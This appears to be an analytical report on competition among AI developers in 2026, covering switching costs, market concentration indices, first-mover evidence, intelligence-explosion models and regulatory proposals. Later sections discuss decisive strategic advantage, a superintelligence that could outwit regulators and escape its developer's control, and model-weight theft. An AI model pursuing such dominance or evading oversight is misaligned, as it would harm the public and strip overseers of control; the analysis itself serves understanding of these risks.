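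Agents may be harder to replace. According to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), Claude Code is so embedded in customers' compliance rules and their automated systems for testing and releasing software that a better rival model won't displace it. PitchBook thinks a lead on benchmarks loses half its value within six to twelve months but that switching costs last. But in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes describes switching costs as something Anthropic still has to create.

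The third quarter of 2026 was a partial test of how easily companies can switch AI suppliers. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled because people disliked several of its models, its strongest one had problems with data retention, and OpenAI's new Astra was impressive. OpenAI's business sales doubled that quarter, its finance chief said in an interview quoted by 孙 (2026) in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from more than 140% to about 47%, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI could hardly have gained so quickly if companies found it very hard to try another supplier. But Anthropic's revenue still rose by more than $5 billion, so most of its customers presumably stayed, and many may have bought from both.

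Many companies buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* includes figures from the data company Yipit, which tracks about 1,000 medium-sized and large companies. Around 85% of them used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic, so at least about 40% used both.

Software can pick a different model for each task, which few people would bother to do with search engines. Suppose a company uses a billion tokens a month, and nine-tenths of its work is routine. At the average prices above, using only closed models would cost $700. If the company sent the routine work to open-weight models and the harder tasks to a closed one, it would pay $117 for the routine work and $70 for the rest, or $187 in total. Developers behind the frontier can survive by doing routine work, but at these prices they need a very large volume of it.

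Lock-in may come instead from the software that supervises a company's agents and decides what each one may touch. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports on an August survey of 169 organisations. Of these, 26% expected an AI developer to run this software for them by the end of 2026, and another 33% expected to combine a developer's service with outside software. Their most common worry about handing it over, named by 28%, was that they couldn't freely mix models and tools. Of the 75 that used OpenAI's agent tools, 69% had made them their main system, compared with 38% of the 45 that used Anthropic's. A company that has built its permissions and procedures on one developer's system will find it much harder to leave than one that only buys tokens.

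### Defaults and bundling

Google can gain Gemini users through products people already use. Pejic points out that Google owns a search engine, phone software, a cloud business and its own AI chips, and that it includes AI in its office software, Workspace. An accountant whose spreadsheet already has an assistant may not pay for another. Partly for this reason, Pejic expects the contest to narrow to Google and Anthropic.

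Menlo Ventures' figures seem to contradict him. Google's share of what companies spend on APIs, the connections through which their software calls a model, fell from 21% to 9% in a year. But the figures probably miss much of Google's AI business, because they don't count Gemini when a company gets it as part of a Workspace subscription. Google's record with bundling is mixed. It paid billions to make its search engine the default and kept its lead, but it also pushed YouTube's users towards Google+, and that failed. A default seems to help most when the product is already about as good as its rivals.

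Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, works out when favouritism would pay. In this mathematical model, one company owns an AI model, sells access to it to the makers of other applications, and sells an application of its own. It can give its rivals slower responses, or let them send the model less text at a time, without raising their prices. It gains by doing so if

α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] > p × ρ × η / q.

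The left side is the company's extra profit on its own application, which depends on α, the share of an application's quality that comes from the AI model; m, the profit margin on the company's application; S, that application's market share; and s, each rival's market share. The right side is the income from selling access that the company loses, where p is the price of access, ρ is the chance that a rival enters the market, q is the quality of service that rivals get, and η is the percentage by which the number of rivals falls when that quality drops by 1%.

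Suppose half of an application's quality comes from the AI model, the company's own application has half the market, each rival has a tenth, and m is 2 in the model's units. The left side, the company's gain from treating rivals badly, is 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.30. With p at 0.5, ρ at 0.8 and q at 0.5, the right side, its loss from doing so, is 0.8 × η. If rivals have nowhere else to go and η is only 0.25, the loss is 0.20, so the company profits by treating them badly. If they can easily move to another AI developer and η is 0.5, the loss is 0.40, so the company does better to serve them well.

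Besanson extends the model to assistants that steer requests towards their owner's services. A company that makes phones or office software could do roughly this with its own AI. Another extension covers a company that reserves its strongest model for chosen partners. In April 2026 Anthropic sold Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone but restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, to selected organisations. Anthropic gave safety reasons, but the restriction still gives a partner with the stronger model an advantage over its competitors. Besanson expects this kind of advantage to last longer than one based on better service on a shared model, which ordinary competition wears away.

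The model has only one AI provider, whereas companies in 2026 could choose among at least three, and many used more than one. It also doesn't distinguish rivals that go out of business from those that change provider. Besanson's estimate that Google and OpenAI have the most reason to discriminate rests partly on judgement, because nobody has measured most of the quantities involved. The model therefore shows when favouritism would be profitable, but it isn't evidence that any company practises it.

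### Entry

The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024, and 47 in April 2026. Over three years, the number offering the best model at some price rose from two to eight. A head start and a great deal of money haven't guaranteed the lead, either. Goldstein and Salib recall that Google looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017. Its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it had far more money and computers than any start-up. OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it, though with billions from large technology companies, including Google.

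Newcomers depend on a few companies for their chips. According to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, one company supplies about 86% of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins a chip's parts, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. These suppliers serve many developers, so their power doesn't by itself favour one. But when chips are scarce, a developer with long contracts or its own chip designs, as Google has, can grow while a newcomer waits for supply.

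Entering the market is also much easier than earning money in it. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 69% of what businesses spent on using AI in 2026, up from 50% a year earlier.

### How concentrated the market is

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared market shares in per cent:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

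The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four firms with 25% each score 4 × 625 = 2,500. If one of the four grows to 70% and the others shrink to 10% each, the index rises to 4,900 + 300 = 5,200. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. US antitrust agencies regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

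Akimitsu, using data up to July 2026, calculates a concentration index of about 490 for AI developers from the number of models each released in 2025. Shares of use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to whichever model the customer picks, give 1,149. The index is much higher when it is based on money. In 2026 Anthropic had 55% of companies' API spending, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, so the index was at least 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067. The table adds the same calculation for 2025 and one for the third-quarter revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI.

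| What the shares measure | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Models released, 2025 (Akimitsu) | About 490 | 20 |
| Use on OpenRouter, July 2026 (Akimitsu) | 1,149 | 9 |
| Companies' API spending, 2025 (from Menlo Ventures' shares) | About 2,770 | 3.6 |
| Companies' API spending, 2026 (from Menlo Ventures' shares) | About 4,070 | 2.5 |
| Revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI only, third quarter of 2026 | About 5,300 | 1.9 |

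The last row overstates concentration because it leaves out every other developer. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* also leaves out Google and Microsoft, which aren't start-ups.

A count of releases gives every model equal weight, however many people use it. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the 2025 count, but most earn little abroad. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about two-thirds of activity on OpenRouter. Its customers like to compare models, and more than half of its use comes from outside the United States. Large companies barely show up there because they often buy through negotiated contracts or a cloud company. Measuring spending gives more weight to whoever charges more, usually the developer with the best closed model.

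Even surveys of spending disagree. a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, found that OpenAI received about 56% of large companies' spending on models. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, put OpenAI's share at 27% in 2025 and Anthropic's at 40%. Each firm therefore ranked a company it had invested in first. The firms also asked different people different questions. According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*, a16z surveyed 100 chief information officers at some of the world's largest companies. Menlo Ventures' shares cover only API spending, which leaves out staff subscriptions to ChatGPT.

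Marshall also cites figures from Ramp, which handles companies' card payments and bills. In August 2026, 43.8% of the American businesses in Ramp's index paid Anthropic and 39.8% paid OpenAI, but in September Ramp's data on spending by model showed OpenAI's Astra passing Anthropic's Fable. In Marshall's own monthly survey, the leader among systems for running agents changed from Microsoft to Anthropic, back to Microsoft and then to OpenAI between spring and August, as the mix of respondents changed, so a single survey is weak evidence that any company is winning.

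Revenue and spending are better indicators than model releases of which developers can pay for their next model. By those measures, the market is already highly concentrated, and it became more so in 2026. But we can't tell from the concentration index whether the leader's market position is secure.

### How OpenAI lost the revenue lead

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and dominated the market for about a year. Its share of the business market was 50% at the end of 2023. By mid-2025 it had fallen to 25%, while Anthropic had 32%, according to Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025). Ramp's data showed Anthropic passing OpenAI in the number of business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

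Total revenue followed within months. The growth rates that 孙 and The Straits Times report make it possible to work back from the third quarter:

| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI revenue | Anthropic revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First | About $5.7 billion | About $4.8 billion |
| Second | About $6.7 billion | About $11.6 billion |
| Third | About $10 billion | About $17 billion |

The two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, which may exaggerate the gap. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company that keeps $20, for example, the developer might report either $100 or $80. This could change the date when one company's revenue passed the other's, but it probably doesn't explain a gap of $7 billion.

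ChatGPT kept its audience, with 1.2 billion weekly users by October, nearly 100 million of them paying. Consumers provided about half of OpenAI's revenue, or only about $4 per weekly user in the third quarter. Anthropic sold mainly to businesses, whose agents can work all day. On OpenRouter, agents accounted for 80% of all tokens by autumn 2026, and Menlo Ventures estimates that annual sales of the AI developers' own coding agents rose from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. OpenAI had the most users, but revenue had come to depend more on how much work the models did.

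Pejic blames OpenAI for putting consumers ahead of businesses. OpenAI has since cut prices, dropped a video app and put more money into Codex, its coding tool. Its revenue grew slightly faster than Anthropic's in the third quarter, and in November its president said that businesses now provide most of its sales. OpenAI's business hasn't shrunk since it lost first place. Its third-quarter revenue was 2.6 times that of a year earlier, though its operating loss also grew.

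### How often first movers keep the lead

OpenAI's slip is ordinary by the standards of other industries. In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), the marketing scholars Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis tested the common belief that the first company into a market tends to win it. Earlier studies had relied largely on what surviving companies reported about themselves, which left out pioneers that had failed. Golder and Tellis instead searched old publications for the history of about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They found that 47% of pioneers had failed and that pioneers still led only 11% of the categories. Their later book, *Will and Vision* (2001), covers 66 categories and reports that 64% of pioneers had failed and 9% led.

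Companies that led while a market was first growing quickly did much better. They entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, only 8% failed, and about half still led when the study ended. OpenAI fits this group better, because people had used chatbots for decades before ChatGPT but never in such numbers. That would give it roughly even odds of still leading many years from now. However, many of the markets studied were for household goods, which change far more slowly than AI models.

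Network effects don't reliably protect a pioneer either. Raji Srinivasan, Gary Lilien and Arvind Rangaswamy studied 45 categories of office products and consumer durables in *First in, First out?* (2004). Pioneers generally survived for less time where network effects were stronger, although the opposite held for radically new and technologically intensive products. AI is both, but its network effects are weak. These studies measured survival and market share rather than how much a displaced pioneer's owners got back, so a pioneer that lost its lead and was then sold at a high price may count as a failure.

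### Search, social networks and AI models compared

AI models resemble search more than social networks, mainly because they have high fixed costs and can be bundled with other products. They differ from both in that companies readily use several models at once.

| Feature | Search | Social networks | AI models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct network effects | None | Very strong among friends, weak for strangers' videos | Very weak |
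| Learning from usage data | Strong, especially for rare searches | Useful for choosing what to show | Some, though developers can also train without users |
| Economies of scale | Strong | Present, but less important than friends | Very strong at the frontier, weak behind it |
| Switching costs | Low | High if friends don't move too | Low for chat and tokens, probably rising for agents |
| Using several at once | Easy but uncommon | Common when the networks do different jobs | Common among companies |
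| Defaults and bundling | Important for keeping the lead | Failed for Google+, helped Threads | Google is well placed, but its gains are hard to measure |
| Ease of entry | Very hard once Google led | Easy to open a site, hard to attract people's friends | 47 developers, but three receive 69% of business spending |
| Outcome | One winner with about 90% of searches | One main friend network and several specialised ones | Two companies far ahead in revenue, which have already changed places |

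## Whether the first developer to reach superintelligence could keep rivals out

The lead in AI has already passed from one developer to another, as it did among search engines before Google and social networks before Facebook. People who expect this turnover to end say the older markets are a poor guide because recursive self-improvement might let the first developer to achieve it pull ahead permanently.

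### From Good's last invention to a decisive advantage

The statistician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could then design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". Some quotations end there, including the one in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, but the longer version on Bookmate adds the condition that the machine must be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control.

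Good's premises don't guarantee an intelligence explosion, because each improvement could be smaller than the last. If the first machine designs one that is 10% better, and the next improvements are 5%, 2.5% and so on, no machine in the series will be more than about 21% better than the first.

Good was also writing about machines and humanity, not about one company and its competitors. Bostrom considered competitors in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he introduced the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) quotes his definition, a developer's lead in technology and other things "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A company can ruin its competitors with far less, by offering something customers prefer at a price the others can't match.

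Many people found Bostrom's scenario unrealistic because it seemed to need one project to leap far ahead while the others stood still. They thought several projects would more likely advance close together, and those behind could join forces against the leader. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that no such leap is needed. If AI progress were like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, a three-month lead would be worth 2.5 to 25 years of industrial progress. Kokotajlo's later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* concedes that one of the post's key arguments was flawed and offers an improved version. The three-month calculation also assumes that rivals would still need three months to catch up when everything else is moving up to 100 times faster, but AI may speed up copying too.

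AI already does much of the work of building AI. According to SmarterX's summary of Anthropic's June 2026 paper on the subject, Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its software. In March 2024 Claude could handle programming tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later it could handle 12-hour tasks. But Anthropic thinks AI is more likely to do most of the work while people still choose the direction than to reach full self-improvement.

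### What a three-month lead is worth

A small equation shows what self-improvement does to a lead. Let A be a developer's ability, measured by how much research its AI can do on a given set of chips, and suppose that

dA/dt = kA^(1+e),

where t is time in years and k sets the overall speed. If e is zero, A grows by the same percentage every month. If e is positive, better AI speeds up its own improvement, and the percentage rises. If e is negative, A still grows, but by a smaller percentage each month.

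Set k at 1 and the leader's ability at 1 to begin with. The follower is on exactly the same path, three months behind.

| Time | Leader's ability, e = 0.5 | Follower's ability, e = 0.5 | Leader's advantage, e = 0.5 | Leader's advantage, e = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.79 | 1.27 times | 1.31 times |
| 12 months | 4 | 2.56 | 1.56 times | 1.19 times |
| 18 months | 16 | 7.1 | 2.25 times | 1.16 times |
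| 21 months | 64 | 16 | 4 times | 1.15 times |

If e is zero, the advantage stays at 1.28 times. With e at 0.5, it grows from 1.27 times to 4 times by month 21, and at month 24 the equation gives an infinite ability. That can't happen, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

In both cases the follower stays three months behind, and it also reaches 64, in month 24. A positive e alone therefore doesn't produce a permanent winner. To win permanently, the leader has to use its three months to do something the follower can't undo, or improve faster than the follower.

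The leader might improve faster if it has more computing power. Suppose e is still 0.5, but the follower has less computing power, so that its k is 0.8, and it starts three months behind. It is then nearly seven months behind when it reaches the ability the leader had after a year, and nine months behind when it reaches an ability of 64. Self-improvement alone widens the lead only in ability, but a modest difference in resources also lengthens it in months.

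A fourfold advantage means that the leader's AI does four times as much work per chip, so a follower with four times as many chips could do as much work in total. But the follower still couldn't do tasks that only the better AI can do, however many copies it ran.

### Whether AI research speeds itself up

Nobody has measured e directly. The closest measure is r, the returns to research, which Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated for the research group Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. If doubling research effort doubles the efficiency of AI software, r is 1. If it quadruples efficiency, r is 2. Once AI does the research, greater efficiency means more AI researchers on the same chips, so each round's output is the next round's input. With r at 1.2, doubling the effort multiplies efficiency by 2.3, and that gain multiplies it by a further 2.7. With r at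 0.8, the factors are 1.7 and then 1.6, and they keep shrinking towards 1. In the equation above, e is positive when r is more than 1 and negative when it is less.

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. All three central estimates were above 1, but the uncertainty was large enough that r could also be below 1. The number of papers is also a poor measure of effort. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique that came largely from image research, so counting papers on language models misses some of the effort behind their progress.

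Their second estimate uses OpenAI's spending and staff. Since late 2022 its computing power had grown at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85. About two-thirds of its research money went on computing, so its research effort, weighted by spending, grew at about 1.15 a year. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1. Dividing efficiency growth by effort growth gives an r of about 0.96, so close to 1 that a small error in any input could put it above 1.

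A larger correction is needed because automation gives a developer many more researchers but not the chips to run their experiments. If the supply of chips stays fixed and chips provide two-thirds of the research effort, Ho and Whitfill calculate that every estimate of r has to be divided by three. That would put them all below 1 and lower the OpenAI figure to about 0.32. The supply isn't fixed, though, because developers keep buying more chips. The division also depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which is largely a guess. Ho and Whitfill would like someone to test this by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each achieves.

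Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is more optimistic about the feedback, concluding that automated research could overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Sytsma takes a speed-up of three to six times from this work. If software efficiency doubles every six months without automation, that speed-up would make it double every one to two months. Three months of progress would then multiply efficiency by 2.8 to 8, compared with 1.4 without automation. A single jump in speed would therefore make a three-month lead a much bigger advantage, even if e is zero or negative and no explosion follows.

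Another limit is how many researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. However many engineers join the team, the factory won't be twice as productive ten minutes later, because somebody has to find the improvements, install them and test them, usually in several rounds. AI research has similar limits, because some computations have to wait for earlier ones and a million AI researchers are useful only if they don't all have the same idea.

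Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for the tools that divide up research and combine the results. If it improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, a technological explosion goes ahead as the usual calculations predict. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI itself, the explosion is slower. If it improves more slowly than AI, automation may speed up progress without making it keep accelerating. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably cause an explosion, but doesn't claim to know which case applies to AI. One way to find out would be to give the same research problem to larger and larger teams of AI agents and see when extra agents stop helping.

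Some critics reject the idea outright. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the hypothesis's best-known defenders, including Bostrom, never justified their assumptions about growth. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, calls recursive self-improvement an old Silicon Valley trope and says that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. Since Newport wrote that in September, AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, which shows that it can do original research. He could still be right that its improvements won't compound quickly enough to matter. In that case the race would have no end point, and AI developers would go on competing much as they do now.

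Who benefits also depends on the kind of intelligence explosion. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, think that one driven by software alone would probably concentrate power in a single company or country. It could happen inside one developer's data centres, without outside help. An explosion that also relied on AI to design better chips and build more of them would need chip designers, factories and power stations, which belong to many companies in many countries, all of which would expect to be paid. The bottleneck that Ho and Whitfill describe therefore makes a single winner less likely in two ways, by slowing a software explosion and by making the leader share the gains with its suppliers.

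### What a leader could do with its lead

Suppose the leader's AI does four tasks an hour on a chip that costs $2 an hour to run, and the follower's does one. A task costs the leader 50 cents and the follower $2. Customers would pay up to $10 a task. If the leader has enough chips for only half the tasks customers want done, it can fill all its capacity at $9, and the follower can sell the rest at a similar price and make about $7 on each. The leader can price the follower out only if it has enough chips for everybody and charges less than the follower's $2 cost.

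The leader would therefore want more chips, but data centres and chip factories take longer than three months to build. Sytsma cites estimates of 15 months to five and a half years for a data centre, and two and a half to six and a half years for a chip factory. The leader could get chips sooner by renting them from its rivals. An hour on one chip produces up to $40 worth of work for the leader and $10 worth for the follower, so the leader can offer more rent than the follower would earn by using the chip itself. A follower that owns its data centres could then lose the race and still have a profitable business. One that rents its computing power would have little to sell, unless it had a long contract at a low price and the right to sublet.

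This assumes that both developers' AI can do the task. If only the leader's can, for example because the task involves designing a drug that the follower's AI would never find, the follower can't sell that service at any price, though the follower's chips would still be worth renting.

Sytsma, an economist at the think tank RAND, tried to work out when an early lead becomes permanent. He simulated two blocs of countries, giving one a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months in advanced AI. In the simulations, better AI leads to wider use, wider use improves the AI, and the income pays for more hardware. Over 20 simulated years, the gap closed in about a fifth of 4,000 runs. In about half, the leading bloc's income reached 100 times the other's. In the rest, the gap was set to keep growing, but after 20 years the leader was only about 30% richer on average.

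An intelligence explosion occurred in 96% of the runs that reached the hundredfold gap. But Sytsma didn't know how strongly AI would improve itself, so he drew a value at random between −0.3 and 0.5. Any positive value counts as an explosion, so about five runs in eight started with one. The share of all runs that reached the gap, which was half, therefore mostly reflects the range he chose and isn't a forecast.

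Two of his results depend less on that range. First, the length of the head start made almost no difference to how often the gap closed, which happened in about a fifth of the runs with either a three-month or a 24-month start. A longer start mainly made the winner's lead bigger. Second, the follower's countermeasures worked far better without an explosion. Sytsma had the follower restrict the leader's access to chips and infrastructure once the leader was five times richer. The toughest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an explosion and in 12% of those with one.

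Companies buy chips from the same makers, hire from the same pool of researchers and sell to the same customers, so ideas should spread between them faster than between hostile blocs of countries. But a country can be poor for decades, while a company that can't pay its lenders is finished within months. Even in the runs with an explosion, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to appear, and many companies would have run out of money well before that.

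### How rivals catch up

A follower can copy a stronger AI through distillation. It sends the leader's model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. It then gets much of the benefit of the leader's research without paying for the experiments that failed. According to a summary of the dispute in Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026), Chinese models have 90% of the capabilities of American ones at a lower price, and American developers want Washington to regulate distillation.

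A follower can distil only a model it can use. A leader could keep its strongest model to itself, as Anthropic did in part when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. It would then lose the income from selling that model, which it might need to buy chips. If e is positive, though, withholding the model becomes more attractive as the race goes on, because each month of private use adds more to the lead.

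Methods also spread through publications and guesswork. DeepSeek, for example, matched OpenAI's o1 only four months after OpenAI previewed it. Knowing that something is possible saves a competitor a lot of time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes three eras of language models: early scaling, reasoning and agentic. In each, a leading developer jumped ahead, then the others worked out what it had done and closed the gap.

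Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, including which ideas didn't work. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example. But Trammell points out that AI systems doing research presumably won't be tempted to leave and found a competitor. If a developer hands most of its research to AI, fewer people will know how its best model works, and rivals will start to learn less from departing employees.

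Theft is the quickest way to catch up. A model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up ten terabytes and fits on a single hard drive. A rival that steals the file has the leader's ability as soon as it has the chips to run it. Stolen designs can help too. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. A developer with much better AI might also have much better security, so its rivals' best chance to steal probably comes early.

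All of these channels help a rich follower more than a poor one, because a new method is most useful to whoever has the most chips to run it on. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $45 billion with its chips and takes a year or two to build. If a small start-up discovered a far cheaper way to train AI, the established developers would work out the method and use it in the data centres they already own long before the start-up had one that size. This is bad for newcomers but good for the second-place developer, which has nearly as many chips as the leader and can copy its methods in months.

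The lag of Chinese developers gives a rough idea of how much copying helps. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If software efficiency doubles every six months, making up for a tenfold difference in chips takes about 20 months of progress. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The comparison is loose, since spending on computing includes the cost of serving customers and other Chinese companies have more money than these two. Still, it suggests that copying, clever engineering or both make up for much of the difference in chips.

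### How large the gaps are now

There is almost no measured gap between the leading developers. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, reports that the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were tied on it at about 174 in late November. In September, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164. OpenAI's model was better at mathematics, but Anthropic's was three points ahead in software engineering.

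Epoch AI found that open-weight models have been four months, or 8 points on the same index, behind the best closed models on average since January 2026. At that rate, OpenAI's two-point lead in September equaled about a month. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the open-weight gap widened slightly between October 2025 and June 2026.

The lag may also be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 tests. Open models were four to six months behind on public tests, but eight to ten months behind on tests whose questions were kept private. Developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or not, which raises their scores more than their usefulness. In finding and exploiting security flaws, the lag was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The gap between American and Chinese developers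 has varied between four and 14 months since 2023, but it hasn't widened steadily, as it would if e were strongly positive.

These gaps are between models that the public can use. Parekh reproduces OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict the next word of a text, where a lower number is better. GPT-6 Astra scored about 0.78, GPT-6.2 Astra about 0.76, and a model that OpenAI hasn't released about 0.73. The improvement from the best public model to the unreleased one is larger than the improvement between the two public models. Anthropic has unreleased models too, and nobody outside the two companies can tell whose are better. If one developer began to pull ahead, customers and investors might not find out until late.

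The near tie shows that no developer today has a lead as large as the argument requires. The follower in the table began three months behind, and the real follower is closer than that. The near tie does not rule out self-improvement separating the two, because with e at 0.5 the leader in the table is only 1.56 times better after a year, and the gap opens mainly in the last few months.

### Whether a government would let the winner keep the prize

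A company with Bostrom's decisive advantage would be stronger than the state it was based in, and few governments would wait for that to happen. The United States has taken over a dangerous technology before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the owner of all the country's bomb material and reactors, and companies ran the plants under contract. US law entitles the owners of a seized business to compensation, but a court would have to decide what the shares were worth, and it could choose a value well below what a monopoly on superintelligence would earn. After Yandex won the Russian search market, its foreign owners had to sell at half price or less.

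A government could instead make the winner share its technology. In 1956 AT&T, which ran nearly all of America's telephones, settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, to almost any American company for free. AT&T kept its telephone monopoly, but other companies made the large profits from transistors. A similar order for AI would help the losing developers more than distillation would.

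In September 2026 Amodei called for the leading companies to slow the improvement of their models. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, reports that Altman and Musk quickly supported the call, that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it more cautiously, and that the White House pushed back. In November Amodei (2026) set out more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

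If only the leader waits 90 days, a follower three months behind catches up. If every developer waits 90 days after reaching the same stage, the follower stays three months behind and both arrive later. Each company therefore has good reason to support a rule for everyone and to avoid being the first to wait. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's October prospectus as saying that it would slow down only along with the industry. A month later, however, Anthropic unilaterally postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that this would delay dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days.

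On November 30, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman instead proposed that developers agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only when they can show that their safeguards are good enough (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

A limit of this kind would do more than a waiting period to keep the other developers in business. The first developer to reach it would have to stop while the others caught up. In the table, a limit of 64 would stop the leader in month 21, and the follower would draw level in month 24. The developers would then compete on price, products and chips, as they do now. The first developer to prove its safeguards would get a new head start, but only up to the next limit.

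Measuring ability for such a rule is hard. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, the measure of word prediction described above. Parekh reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that each company calculates it on its own data, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Perplexity also doesn't capture what a model gains by reasoning at length before it answers, so a developer could stay under the limit and still build something much more capable than its rivals had.

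These proposals would also suit the companies that made them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry writes the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, argues that the American giants want to stop fighting one another and be protected from China, and that stories about the danger of superintelligence may help them get both. The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented, since a company can fear both its product and its competitors. If Doctorow is right, the result would be an oligopoly under government protection, in which the second and third companies keep a comfortable share. None of these arrangements would bind a Chinese developer unless China agreed.

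### If nobody controls it

The headline of a Bangor Daily News opinion piece, *Nobody wins the race to superintelligence* (2026), sums up a view that has become common. Good's argument depended on the machine staying under control, and a race gives developers a reason to neglect control. Newport reports that several Anthropic employees said in September that the kind of AI they are building could kill billions of people within a few years, though he thinks this fear is misplaced. If AI did kill billions of people, the company that reached superintelligence first would be worth as little as its rivals.

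In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, engineers and allies matter too. If AI became so powerful that none of those things mattered, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. Similarly, a company's superintelligence that could beat every competitor, outwit every regulator and invent whatever it needed would also be the hardest for the company to control. That makes it harder to explain how shareholders would profit from a total victory than from a partial one.

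The winner might build a superintelligence that nobody controls, or a government might take its business without paying. These risks affect what the race is worth to a developer more than they affect who comes out ahead. Suppose a company spends $100 billion for a 5% chance of a $4 trillion business, which has an expected value of $200 billion. If half of the victories end in one of these two ways, the expected value falls to $100 billion and the company only breaks even. This calculation leaves out the harm to everybody else.

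## What has happened so far to AI developers that fell behind

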